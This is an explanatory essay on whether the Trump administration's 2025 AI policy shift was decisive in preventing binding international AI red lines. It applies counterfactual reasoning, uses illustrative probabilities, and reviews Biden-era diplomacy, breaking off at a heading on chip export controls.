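# Did the 2025 change in US policy prevent binding international limits on AI?

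## The call for binding AI limits and the two explanations for its failure

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement prohibits any specified use or behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have held AI summits since 2023, signed declarations, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations and concluded a treaty on AI and human rights, but none of these binds states to avoid using AI in a particular way or to stop companies from doing so.

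The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies, so its position matters a great deal, and that position changed after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president on 20 January 2025. Some observers blame this change, the 2025 policy turn, for the lack of an agreement on binding limits. Others think that rivalry between states and the economic value of AI had already ruled one out, so the turn at most hastened the failure. A later president might recover an agreement if the first explanation is right, but a friendlier White House would not be enough if the second is.

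### Red lines and the call of September 2025

In this debate, a red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that states agree to ban outright. On 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, a coalition of campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments to agree on such bans. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

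Some of the campaign's examples would limit how people use AI. States could forbid anyone to give an AI system nuclear launch authority or to use weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Other examples would limit what AI systems can do, whoever uses them, such as a ban on developing systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The campaign offers these as illustrations, does not press for any one of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

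Whether a limit bans a use or a behaviour determines who has to comply and how anyone could check. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), explains that a ban on a use restricts the people who deploy and operate a system. A ban on a behaviour applies to the developer, who would have to show before release that the system will not do what is banned even when a user tells it to. The post says that developers of many current language models probably could not show this. It also says that some behaviours are much harder to define than others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a tester knows what to look for. "Power-seeking" is harder to define because a system that acquires extra computing power for a harmless task might or might not count.

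The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' plan was more modest than this wording suggests. They hoped that by then either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments would issue a joint statement launching negotiations. The treaty would come later, with a list of prohibitions, a method of verification and an independent body to oversee it. Any judgement that the call failed therefore has to allow for the fact that the organisers did not expect a finished treaty within fifteen months.

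More than 200 individuals and 50 organisations signed the call at its launch, and the list has since passed 300 individuals and 90 organisations. It includes 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did several prominent Chinese researchers, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The signatories also include 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, who no longer had the authority to commit their countries.

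The organisers gained some of this breadth through careful wording. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, they explained that they had left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text containing it. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead.

### Treaties, declarations and company pledges

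A binding agreement creates obligations for its parties under international law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, was the first such agreement on the subject. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, quote its central duty, which is that parties "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry out the convention. A state takes on that duty by ratifying the convention, not just by signing it. A state that ratifies and then does nothing has broken international law, and the other parties can demand that it comply. That demand has a legal basis, but the parties have no police force to enforce it and must rely on diplomacy and reputation.

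The convention is binding, but it sets no red lines. The Global Call's organisers describe the convention as essentially technology-neutral. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban, and leaves the decision to that party. The OECD post therefore overstates what the convention does when it credits it with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

A political declaration is a public statement of shared intent by governments that creates no legal obligation. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made one in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Biden's former national security adviser recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). The subject is on the Global Call's list of possible red lines, and the campaign cites the statement as proof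 that the two powers can agree on a red line. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement did not amount to a formal agreement. If either government let an AI system help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, the other could protest and would presumably stop believing its assurances, but could not accuse it of breaking a treaty.

A company's voluntary commitment is weaker still, because the company can usually drop or rewrite it. In 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising among other things to improve tools for detecting AI-generated content. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that there was no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. Until it expired, a signatory that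 broke its word risked bad publicity but little else under the accord. In September 2026, technology executives met at the White House and signed an accord to "self-police". According to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), the accord was "morally binding", which does not make it binding in law.

### Where governments could have agreed on limits

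Governments had five main places in which to negotiate.

- **The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)** is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It has 128 parties, by the count in Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and they work under a consensus rule, so that one state's objection stops a decision.
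- **The UN General Assembly** seats all 193 member states and can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, although its resolutions on such matters do not themselves bind anyone.
- **The Council of Europe**, a human-rights organisation based in Strasbourg, drafts conventions that states outside Europe can also join.
- **The AI summits** began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, producing declarations and company pledges but no treaties.
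- **Direct talks between the United States and China** began with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a new dialogue, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes.

US policy matters to a different degree in each forum. An objection from either the United States or Russia is enough to block any decision in the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly can proceed without both countries, but the strongest military powers might ignore the resulting treaty. The summits come closest to the Global Call's subject. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify risk thresholds that the most advanced AI systems should not cross without effective safeguards, and 20 technology organisations made similar promises. These were declarations and pledges about managing risks, and they did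 not prohibit anything outright.

### What exists in December 2026

The UN's newest effort is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly created it by resolution, following a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation. The programme covered the opportunities AI offers, the gap between countries that have it and those that do not, safety, and human rights and human oversight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global governance system and controls on autonomous weapons.

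The Global Call's organisers had wanted the Dialogue in Geneva to lead a worldwide consultation and to set out a clear, verifiable list of red lines in its outcome document. Tanner and colleagues report no such list. They do report on the six months of consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to have been more interested in getting a share of AI than in limiting it.

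The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The UN's new scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. The Dialogue's present mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

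Other initiatives have multiplied since then, but none has produced a prohibition. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country had joined, and thought the initiative was more about appearances than clear commitments.

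In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued a political declaration calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the powers that did not join. The United Kingdom, France and Japan are American allies that make their own decisions, and China is a rival with no reason to follow Washington's lead, so the list alone is weak evidence about American influence.

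Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a CCW review conference closed in November without opening treaty negotiations. A few days later, Guterres urged governments to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline falls almost a year after the one in the Global Call.

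### Two explanations

People who stress the 2025 policy change believe that the US government had led international work on AI and then abandoned it. Kraus, writing in August 2025, ranks the Trump administration's influence "chief among" the reasons liberal democracies retreated from AI safety, and names several Biden-era initiatives that had fizzled or lost priority. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States under Trump as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". In an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China. The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's odds of progress.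 This evidence favours the view that the change was decisive, but it does not go as far as the counterfactual claim that binding red lines would probably exist had Biden-era policy continued. Kraus is explaining why interest in safety declined, not why there is no treaty, and gives "deeper reasons" besides Trump. Sullivan's remark implies at most that the talks should have continued.

The rival explanation is that any president would face the same obstacles. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the London policy institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own AI industry by treaty, that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models, and that private companies have outgrown the governments meant to regulate them. It concludes that binding coordination looks "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions".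 McBride and Thierer reached a similar conclusion nine days after Trump's inauguration. They expect states to cheat when their security is at stake, doubt that anyone could verify compliance, and advise the United States not to bind itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the 2024 Geneva talks, held under Biden, "failed to deliver meaningful progress". These sources, too, mostly imply that limits would have failed without the change in US policy, rather than arguing it directly. Chatham House's "current conditions" include American withdrawals from international bodies, which are partly Trump's doing. McBride and Thierer argue that a treaty would not restrain America's rivals, which does not quite mean that governments would never have signed one.

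## What it means to say that a US policy change was decisive

The 2025 change in US policy was decisive if, without it, governments would probably have concluded at least one binding agreement containing a red line. Here, "without it" means with US policy on international AI limits continuing after 20 January 2025 much as it was under Biden, and "probably" means with a chance of more than one half. Someone who thinks an agreement had a one-in-five chance without the change, and that Trump ended that chance, may have good reason to be angry with him but does not believe the change was decisive.

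This definition rests on the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this idea with David Hume and David Lewis. Most philosophers now think it needs refinement. For example, it works badly when an outcome has more than one cause that would have been enough on its own.

### Decisive, contributing and hastening causes

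A contributing cause makes an outcome more likely, even if the outcome would probably have happened anyway. If an agreement had a one-in-five chance under a continued Biden-era policy and almost none after the 2025 change, the change contributed to the failure but was not decisive.

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough by itself to produce it. For example, the CCW works by consensus, so if Russia and the United States both object to opening treaty negotiations, removing only one objection would not allow them to open. By the simple test, neither country caused the failure, although together they did.

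One cause can also preempt another. If Washington never proposes a ban, Beijing never has to decide whether to refuse it. If China would have refused, the missing proposal is still what stopped the treaty, but a different US president would not have got one either. When two states object at the same meeting, both objections are on record, but a refusal that nobody had to make can only be inferred.

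The policy change could have hastened the closing of a route to agreement, which happens when a government withdraws a proposal, ends a series of talks or announces that it will not negotiate. Strictly speaking, it could not have "hastened the failure" of AI limits, as people also say, because governments fail to agree by 31 December 2026 only if the whole period up to that date passes without an agreement. If Trump closed a route in 2025 that another president would have closed in mid-2026, the policy change hastened the closing by about a year, but it affected the outcome only if negotiators could have used that year to finish an agreement.

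### How political scientists test such claims

We cannot observe a 2025 in which US policy did not change. Fearon (1991) explains in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who cannot run experiments have two ways to test a causal claim. They can look for other real cases in which the suspected cause was absent, or they can imagine the same case without it. The second method relies on general principles about how people and states behave and on known facts about the period, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those principles and facts.

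Fearon's main test is "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The supposed change has to be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. Stephen Van Evera, for instance, argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if Europe's leaders had not believed so strongly in the advantages of attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that leaders with defensive plans could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might also have led to war. The same problem arises with AI. Biden-era policy included export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing resented, so a scenario in which Biden's diplomacy continued has to include those controls as well.

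Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for a specific policy decision than for something as large as nationalism, because leaders often considered several options and one can imagine them choosing differently without changing much else. A 2025 without the US policy change is therefore easier to imagine than one without US-Chinese rivalry. This makes the policy change easier to study, but not necessarily more important.

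Fearon also criticises an account of Brazil's 1964 military coup that closely resembles the case for blaming Trump. Alfred Stepan argued that President João Goulart might have avoided the coup by choosing a different political strategy. Fearon objects that Stepan did not work out what would have happened after Goulart chose differently. If no civilian president could have governed for long in that political stalemate, the stalemate explains more of the coup and Goulart's choices explain less. Likewise, showing that Trump abandoned a policy is only the first step in arguing that the policy would have succeeded.

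The best-known list of tests comes from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 1996). Under these tests, an analyst should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. The principles that connect the change to its result should be consistent with each other and with the change itself (cotenability). They should also fit established theory and statistics, and have implications that can be checked against other real events.

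Theory and statistics do not help much with AI treaties. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, observes that international relations has few well-established laws, and that analysts usually have to rely on generalisations that hold only under certain conditions. "States do not accept limits that they cannot verify" and "rivals can agree when both fear the same thing" are two such generalisations. There are no binding AI prohibitions, so there is no useful statistical record of them either.

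Requiring checkable implications is more promising. If rivalry alone was enough to prevent agreement, talks should have gone badly under Biden too, and rivals should have had great trouble agreeing on limits to other weapons. If Washington's attitude was what mattered, talks should have gone noticeably better before January 2025 than afterwards. Historical evidence can count for or against each of these predictions, even though nobody can observe the imagined world.

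Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, accepts the rule about changing as little history as possible but warns that even a small change can alter other events. For example, if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost, he might never have faced Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A president hawkish enough to bomb the missiles would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If those forces had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Lebow also asks what later events might return history to its original course.

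Both sides of the AI dispute have reason to distrust their first impressions. People who know how something turned out tend to forget that they were once unsure, which makes the absence of a treaty look more inevitable than it may have been. Imagining alternatives in detail helps to correct this, but Lebow also describes an experiment in which people who read possible life histories of patients after therapy came to think those histories more likely, even after learning that they were hypothetical. A vivid story about a treaty signed by President Harris could have the same effect. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that even experts on world politics tended to reject stories of near misses that undermined their preferred view of the past.

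### Choosing the "if"

"If Biden-era policy had continued" could mean several things, and which one is meant affects the answer. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) illustrates the general point by asking whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer depends on why there was no oatmeal. Virmajoki would have eaten bread if the children had finished the oatmeal, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

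The most natural counterfactual is that Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president and the Democratic candidate, won the 2024 election. Levy thinks that elections which could easily have gone the other way make good counterfactuals, because they replace a leader without replacing the political system. His example is Al Gore, who lost to George W. Bush in 2000 after a dispute over a few ballots in Florida. Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of US intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too, contrary to what many people believe. By the standards of counterfactual history, Harris could easily have become president, but that does not mean an AI treaty could easily have existed. She would also have brought in her own advisers, and the votes that elected her might have changed the makeup of the Senate.

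A second Biden term would have preserved more of the same officials and habits. But imagining one means changing more of history, because Biden left the race in July 2024. He would have had to stay in and win, and whatever made him popular enough to win might also have elected more Democratic senators. That would have raised the chance of ratifying a treaty for reasons unrelated to AI policy.

A third possibility is to suppose that US policy had stayed exactly as it was in January 2025, and change nothing else. Virmajoki would favour this kind of change because it separates the effect of the policy from the effects of whatever might have kept it in place. But no real government leaves its policy unchanged for two years, and an unchanged policy would include no new offers. If Biden's officials had not offered to negotiate binding red lines by the time they left office, the US would not have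 offered to do so under this supposition.

Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the policy would have kept developing. This is more realistic, because AI systems became much more capable in 2025 and 2026 and any administration would have had to respond. But it gives the analyst a lot of freedom, and Levy warns against "counterfactuals of convenience" that support what the analyst already believes. He takes one safeguard from the historian Niall Ferguson, which is to consider only alternatives that people at the time can be shown to have considered. Ferguson also requires that they wrote these alternatives down, which Levy finds too strict. Even without that requirement, the safeguard would rule out a scenario in which a President Harris suddenly proposes a worldwide ban on self-improving AI, if there is no sign that her party's officials had thought about it.

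Most people who blame the 2025 change seem to imagine that Harris won and that policy then developed along lines already visible in January 2025. That is the fairest version to test, and the frozen policy is a useful check on it. If an agreement appears likely only after the imagined administration makes several bold moves that Biden's never made, continuity doesn't explain the agreement.

Even this version has to allow for later changes of course. Some accounts of the Vietnam War treat the 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of US escalation. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy disagreed. Levy quotes him as saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another will come along. A Harris administration could have given up on AI limits for its own reasons, such as a Chinese technical advance, pressure from American companies or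 a bad result in the 2026 midterm elections. The more such reasons could have arisen, and the more likely each was, the less difference the 2024 election made.

### Choosing the "then"

The supposed result needs the same care. "An agreement on AI" is too vague, and a complete treaty text would be too specific, because every added detail makes the result less likely. Levy recommends a level of detail between the two. For binding limits on AI, this means stating the content, the parties and the date.

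A binding treaty could be as narrow as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or as demanding as a ban on systems that copy themselves. The parties could be the United States and China alone, most of the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or a group of willing governments that includes neither power. A treaty among that last group would not need an American offer or ratification, so a change in US policy could hardly have been decisive for it in the same way.

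The date matters at least as much. If it is the end of 2026, governments have 23 months from Trump's inauguration to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty. Even the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did not expect one by then. If it is the end of 2030, governments have nearly six years, but a new president could reverse the policy again after the 2028 election. Nobody knows yet whether governments will fail by 2030, so one can compare forecasts with and without the 2025 policy change, but cannot yet explain a failure.

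The minimal result is a binding agreement, among any states, that prohibits at least one specified use or behaviour of AI. A stricter one requires the United States and China to be parties. Someone who argues that the policy change was decisive because it prevented the minimal result should not then claim that Trump prevented a comprehensive US-Chinese treaty.

### An example with invented numbers

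Because the dispute is about what was probable, it helps to assign some probabilities. Sekhon argues for comparing probabilities instead of treating causes as all-or-nothing, using the example of Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats help cause revolutions. Barbara Geddes's evidence counts against reading the theory as a claim that threats always produce revolutions, but supports the weaker claim that they make revolutions more likely.

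The numbers that follow are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose an agreement including the United States and its main rivals has to pass three steps by a certain date. The United States has to offer binding limits, the rivals have to accept them, and the necessary governments, including the American one, have to ratify the result. Each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

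Suppose a pessimist gives these steps chances of 30%, 20% and 30% under a continued Biden-era policy, which multiply to a 1.8% chance of agreement. If the 2025 change cut the chance of an American offer from 30% to 2% and left the other two chances alone, the chance of agreement fell to 0.12%, a fifteenth of what it would have been. But the chance of failure rose only from about 98% to 99.9%. Two people could accept all of these numbers and still disagree, one saying that Trump destroyed almost all hope of a treaty and the other that he made almost no difference.

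An optimist might give the steps chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Agreement would then have had a 33.6% chance if the earlier policy had continued, but only a 0.84% chance after the change, a fortyfold reduction. Losing a roughly one-in-three chance of binding limits is serious, but failure was more likely than agreement even under the earlier policy.

A low figure for one detailed path does not show that failure was inevitable. Lebow multiplies five steps of 50% each and gets 3%, but he points out that almost any specific future has a similarly low probability, including many that came about. There may also have been several paths to an agreement. If five independent negotiations each had the pessimist's 1.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 8.7%.

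### Pearl's probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more exact measure of whether a cause was needed, called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025). Here, it is the probability that governments would have reached an agreement if US policy had not changed, given that it did change and they reached no agreement. The change was decisive if this probability is above one half.

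Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions the measure reduces to a short formula:

probability of necessity = (chance of failure with the turn − chance of failure without it) ÷ chance of failure with the turn

One assumption, exogeneity, is that whatever caused the policy change did not also affect the chance of agreement in some other way. This could easily be false. If growing rivalry with China helped to produce the new policy and also made China less willing to agree, comparing worlds with and without the policy change would attribute some of the damage done by rivalry to the policy change. The invented numbers avoid this problem because they directly describe what each policy would have led to, which real evidence does not.

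The other assumption, monotonicity, is that there are no circumstances in which governments would have reached an agreement after the turn but not under a continued Biden-era policy. This could be false. American hostility might have led other states to act by themselves, or a Republican president might have won Senate votes for a treaty that a Democrat could not. The assumption makes little difference here, because without it the formula gives a lower limit, and the upper limit is only slightly higher.

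The pessimist's figure is (0.9988 − 0.982) ÷ 0.9988, or about 1.7%, and the optimist's is (0.9916 − 0.664) ÷ 0.9916, or about 33%. Without the monotonicity assumption, these figures become ranges of 1.7% to 1.8% and 33% to 34%.

| Invented chances of offer, acceptance and ratification | Agreement under continued policy | Agreement after the turn | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.8% | 0.12% | 1.7% |
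| 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 33.6% | 0.84% | 33% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 51.2% | 1.28% | 51% |

So even the optimist should not call the change in US policy decisive. The probability of necessity passes one half only when all three chances reach about 0.8, which is high for a treaty that nobody had begun to negotiate.

Much of the disagreement is about the second and third numbers, the chances that rivals would accept an offer and that governments would ratify the agreement. Even if both sides were certain that a Harris administration would have offered binding limits, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of agreement would rise only to 6%, while the optimist's would rise to 42%. Evidence about American intentions cannot close that gap. But if it showed that no offer was coming, the policy change could not have been decisive, whatever rivals and senators were willing to do.

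The turn could also be a more important cause than rivals' reluctance without being decisive. Fearon says that ranking two causes requires comparing two imagined worlds, each with one cause present and the other absent. In the pessimist's world without the turn, agreement has a 1.8% chance. In a world with the turn but with rivals certain to accept, it has a 0.6% chance (0.02 × 1 × 0.3). Failure is slightly more likely in the second world, so the turn ranks above rivals' reluctance. But if ratification were also certain in that world, the chance would be 2%, and rivals' reluctance and the difficulty of ratification together would rank just above the turn, so the order depends on which obstacles are counted as a single cause.

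### Are the three steps independent?

One objection to this multiplication is that the three steps affect one another. A government is less likely to propose a treaty that it expects its rivals to reject or its own legislature to block. A weak treaty is easier to accept and ratify than a strong one. Lebow's warning that causes are interdependent applies here.

The probabilities can still be multiplied, because each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Rivals' willingness to accept an American offer may be higher than their general enthusiasm for AI limits, since an administration would tend to make its offer when the prospects looked good. It would be a mistake to estimate each step as if it were independent of the others and then multiply.

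That mistake can be large. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of an AI accident that would have frightened everybody. After an accident, the chances of an offer, acceptance and ratification would have been 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Without one, they would have been about 0.23, 0.13 and 0.24. The averages are still the pessimist's 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, but the chance of agreement is 6.4%, not the 1.8% you get by multiplying those averages. Nearly all of that 6.4% comes from the cases with an accident, in which the three obstacles would have weakened together.

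The turn may also have changed more than the first number, because a Chinese government that saw Washington abandon one set of commitments might have become less willing to accept the next American proposal. This would hardly affect the probability of necessity, since an agreement after the turn was already so unlikely in the example. The connections between the steps matter much more in the world where Biden-era policy continued. The pessimist's 0.2 is too low if a sincere American offer would itself have made China more willing to agree, and the optimist's 0.6 is too high if China would have read the offer as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

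## What the Biden administration offered and refused

Between February 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration launched a political declaration on military AI, signed a treaty on AI and human rights, held one round of official talks with China about AI, and banned American security agencies from using AI in nine ways. It never publicly offered to negotiate a binding agreement containing a red line, but its decision to sign the treaty suggests that it was not simply avoiding binding law.

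### The Political Declaration of 2023

The State Department presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. No other country publicly signed at first, which left the United States "largely speaking alone", according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). American diplomats then revised the text, and on 1 November Vice-President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, put the number at 58 by the end of 2024.

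The revised text lists ten measures that states "should" take. These include reviewing whether their military AI complies with international law, putting senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, training the people who use the systems, testing the systems throughout their working lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states undertake to carry out the measures, publicise their commitment, keep talking to one another and encourage other states to join. The Declaration does not prohibit any use of AI, so a state could endorse it and still field an autonomous weapon, as long as it had reviewed and tested the weapon first.

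The Declaration also gives outsiders no way to check what a state is doing. Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023), in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the transparency measure concerns a state's own defence personnel and does not require the state to let anyone else audit its systems. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks is a law professor. They also stress that it adds nothing to states' obligations under international law.

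The first version contained something close to a red line. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, states were to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The revised version omits this clause. Palayer and Bruun report that some governments saw the clause as legitimising nuclear weapons and were reluctant to endorse a text that included it. The United States therefore proposed a non-binding limit, then dropped it to win over other governments.

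China, Washington's main competitor in AI, did not endorse the Declaration, even though it was voluntary and contained no prohibitions. Wang, in the *South China Morning Post*, cites analysts who thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

American officials had their own reasons for preferring a declaration to a treaty. The United States already opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The American Society of International Law's *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) explains that the non-binding approach gave armed forces flexibility and implied that existing law was adequate. Steene and Jenks quote official goals that include preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI.

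Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, gave a more practical reason in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), saying that the format let governments discuss their difficulties with each other in private, without the campaigners who attend larger conferences. The administration also kept military AI out of its main UN initiative, a resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. A senior official told reporters that the omission was a "purposeful choice".

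Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons thought the Declaration was harmful. One official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. Steene and Jenks instead call it "an important first step, but still only a first step". The later steps they describe are regular meetings, exchanges of good practice and stronger international norms, but they do not mention a treaty.

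### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The United States signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists nine other signatories that day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and Israel.

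The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and manage risks, keep enough information for people to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and provide a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban, but the convention itself doesn't ban any.

American negotiators worked to narrow the reach of the Council of Europe's AI convention. According to press reports on the closed-door talks, they wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The compromise gave them much of what they wanted. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but it can do so through its own measures instead of the convention's rules. Each party files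 a declaration of its choice, and the EU's is in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Parties have more latitude on national security. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with other international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

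The Biden administration was willing to sign binding law on AI, not just declarations. But the convention it signed let each government largely decide how to apply it to private companies, and it exempted the armed forces. Most of the red lines proposed in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* concern one of these two areas. For example, a ban on self-replicating systems would have to bind the companies that develop them, and a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would have to bind the military. The signature is therefore weak evidence that the administration would have accepted either ban.

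Biden left office four and a half months after the signing without ratifying the convention, and the United States has not ratified it since. Other countries kept signing after US policy changed in 2025. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory that December, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* (2025). Armenia and Albania brought the total to at least 20 by June 2026.

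Ratification has been slower. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In June, the Dutch database still listed no date of entry into force for the EU. It is hard to blame Trump for the slowness of European governments that had helped write the text.

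### Talks with China and the nuclear statement

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that they were not seeking a joint agreement and that US restrictions on technology exports were not up for negotiation. In Geneva, the American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American "restrictions and pressure". The two delegations did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

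An agreed limit was most likely on nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had each committed to leaving decisions about nuclear use to humans, and invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China was reluctant at first. In September, a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that revived the nuclear clause from the first version of the Political Declaration. Palayer and Bruun count 63 countries that supported it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported at the time that China was not among them. The White House had already disclosed that China had refused to commit to such limits, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

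Two months later, on 16 November, Xi joined Biden in Lima in affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrower wording may explain the change. The Seoul text covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which could include an AI system's analysis of whether an incoming attack is real. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would arguably have complied with it. Xi may also have preferred making a statement directly with the US president to signing a text that other governments had drafted.

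Each government published the statement in its own account of the meeting, and there was no signed joint text. Under international law, states can bind themselves without a signature if they intend to, but neither government expressed that intention, so the statement is a political declaration. It also has no provisions for verification or for what happens if one side breaks its word.

Some later accounts overstate its scope. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes it as an agreement to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, which would have been a much bigger concession because both countries were developing such weapons.

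### Chip export controls

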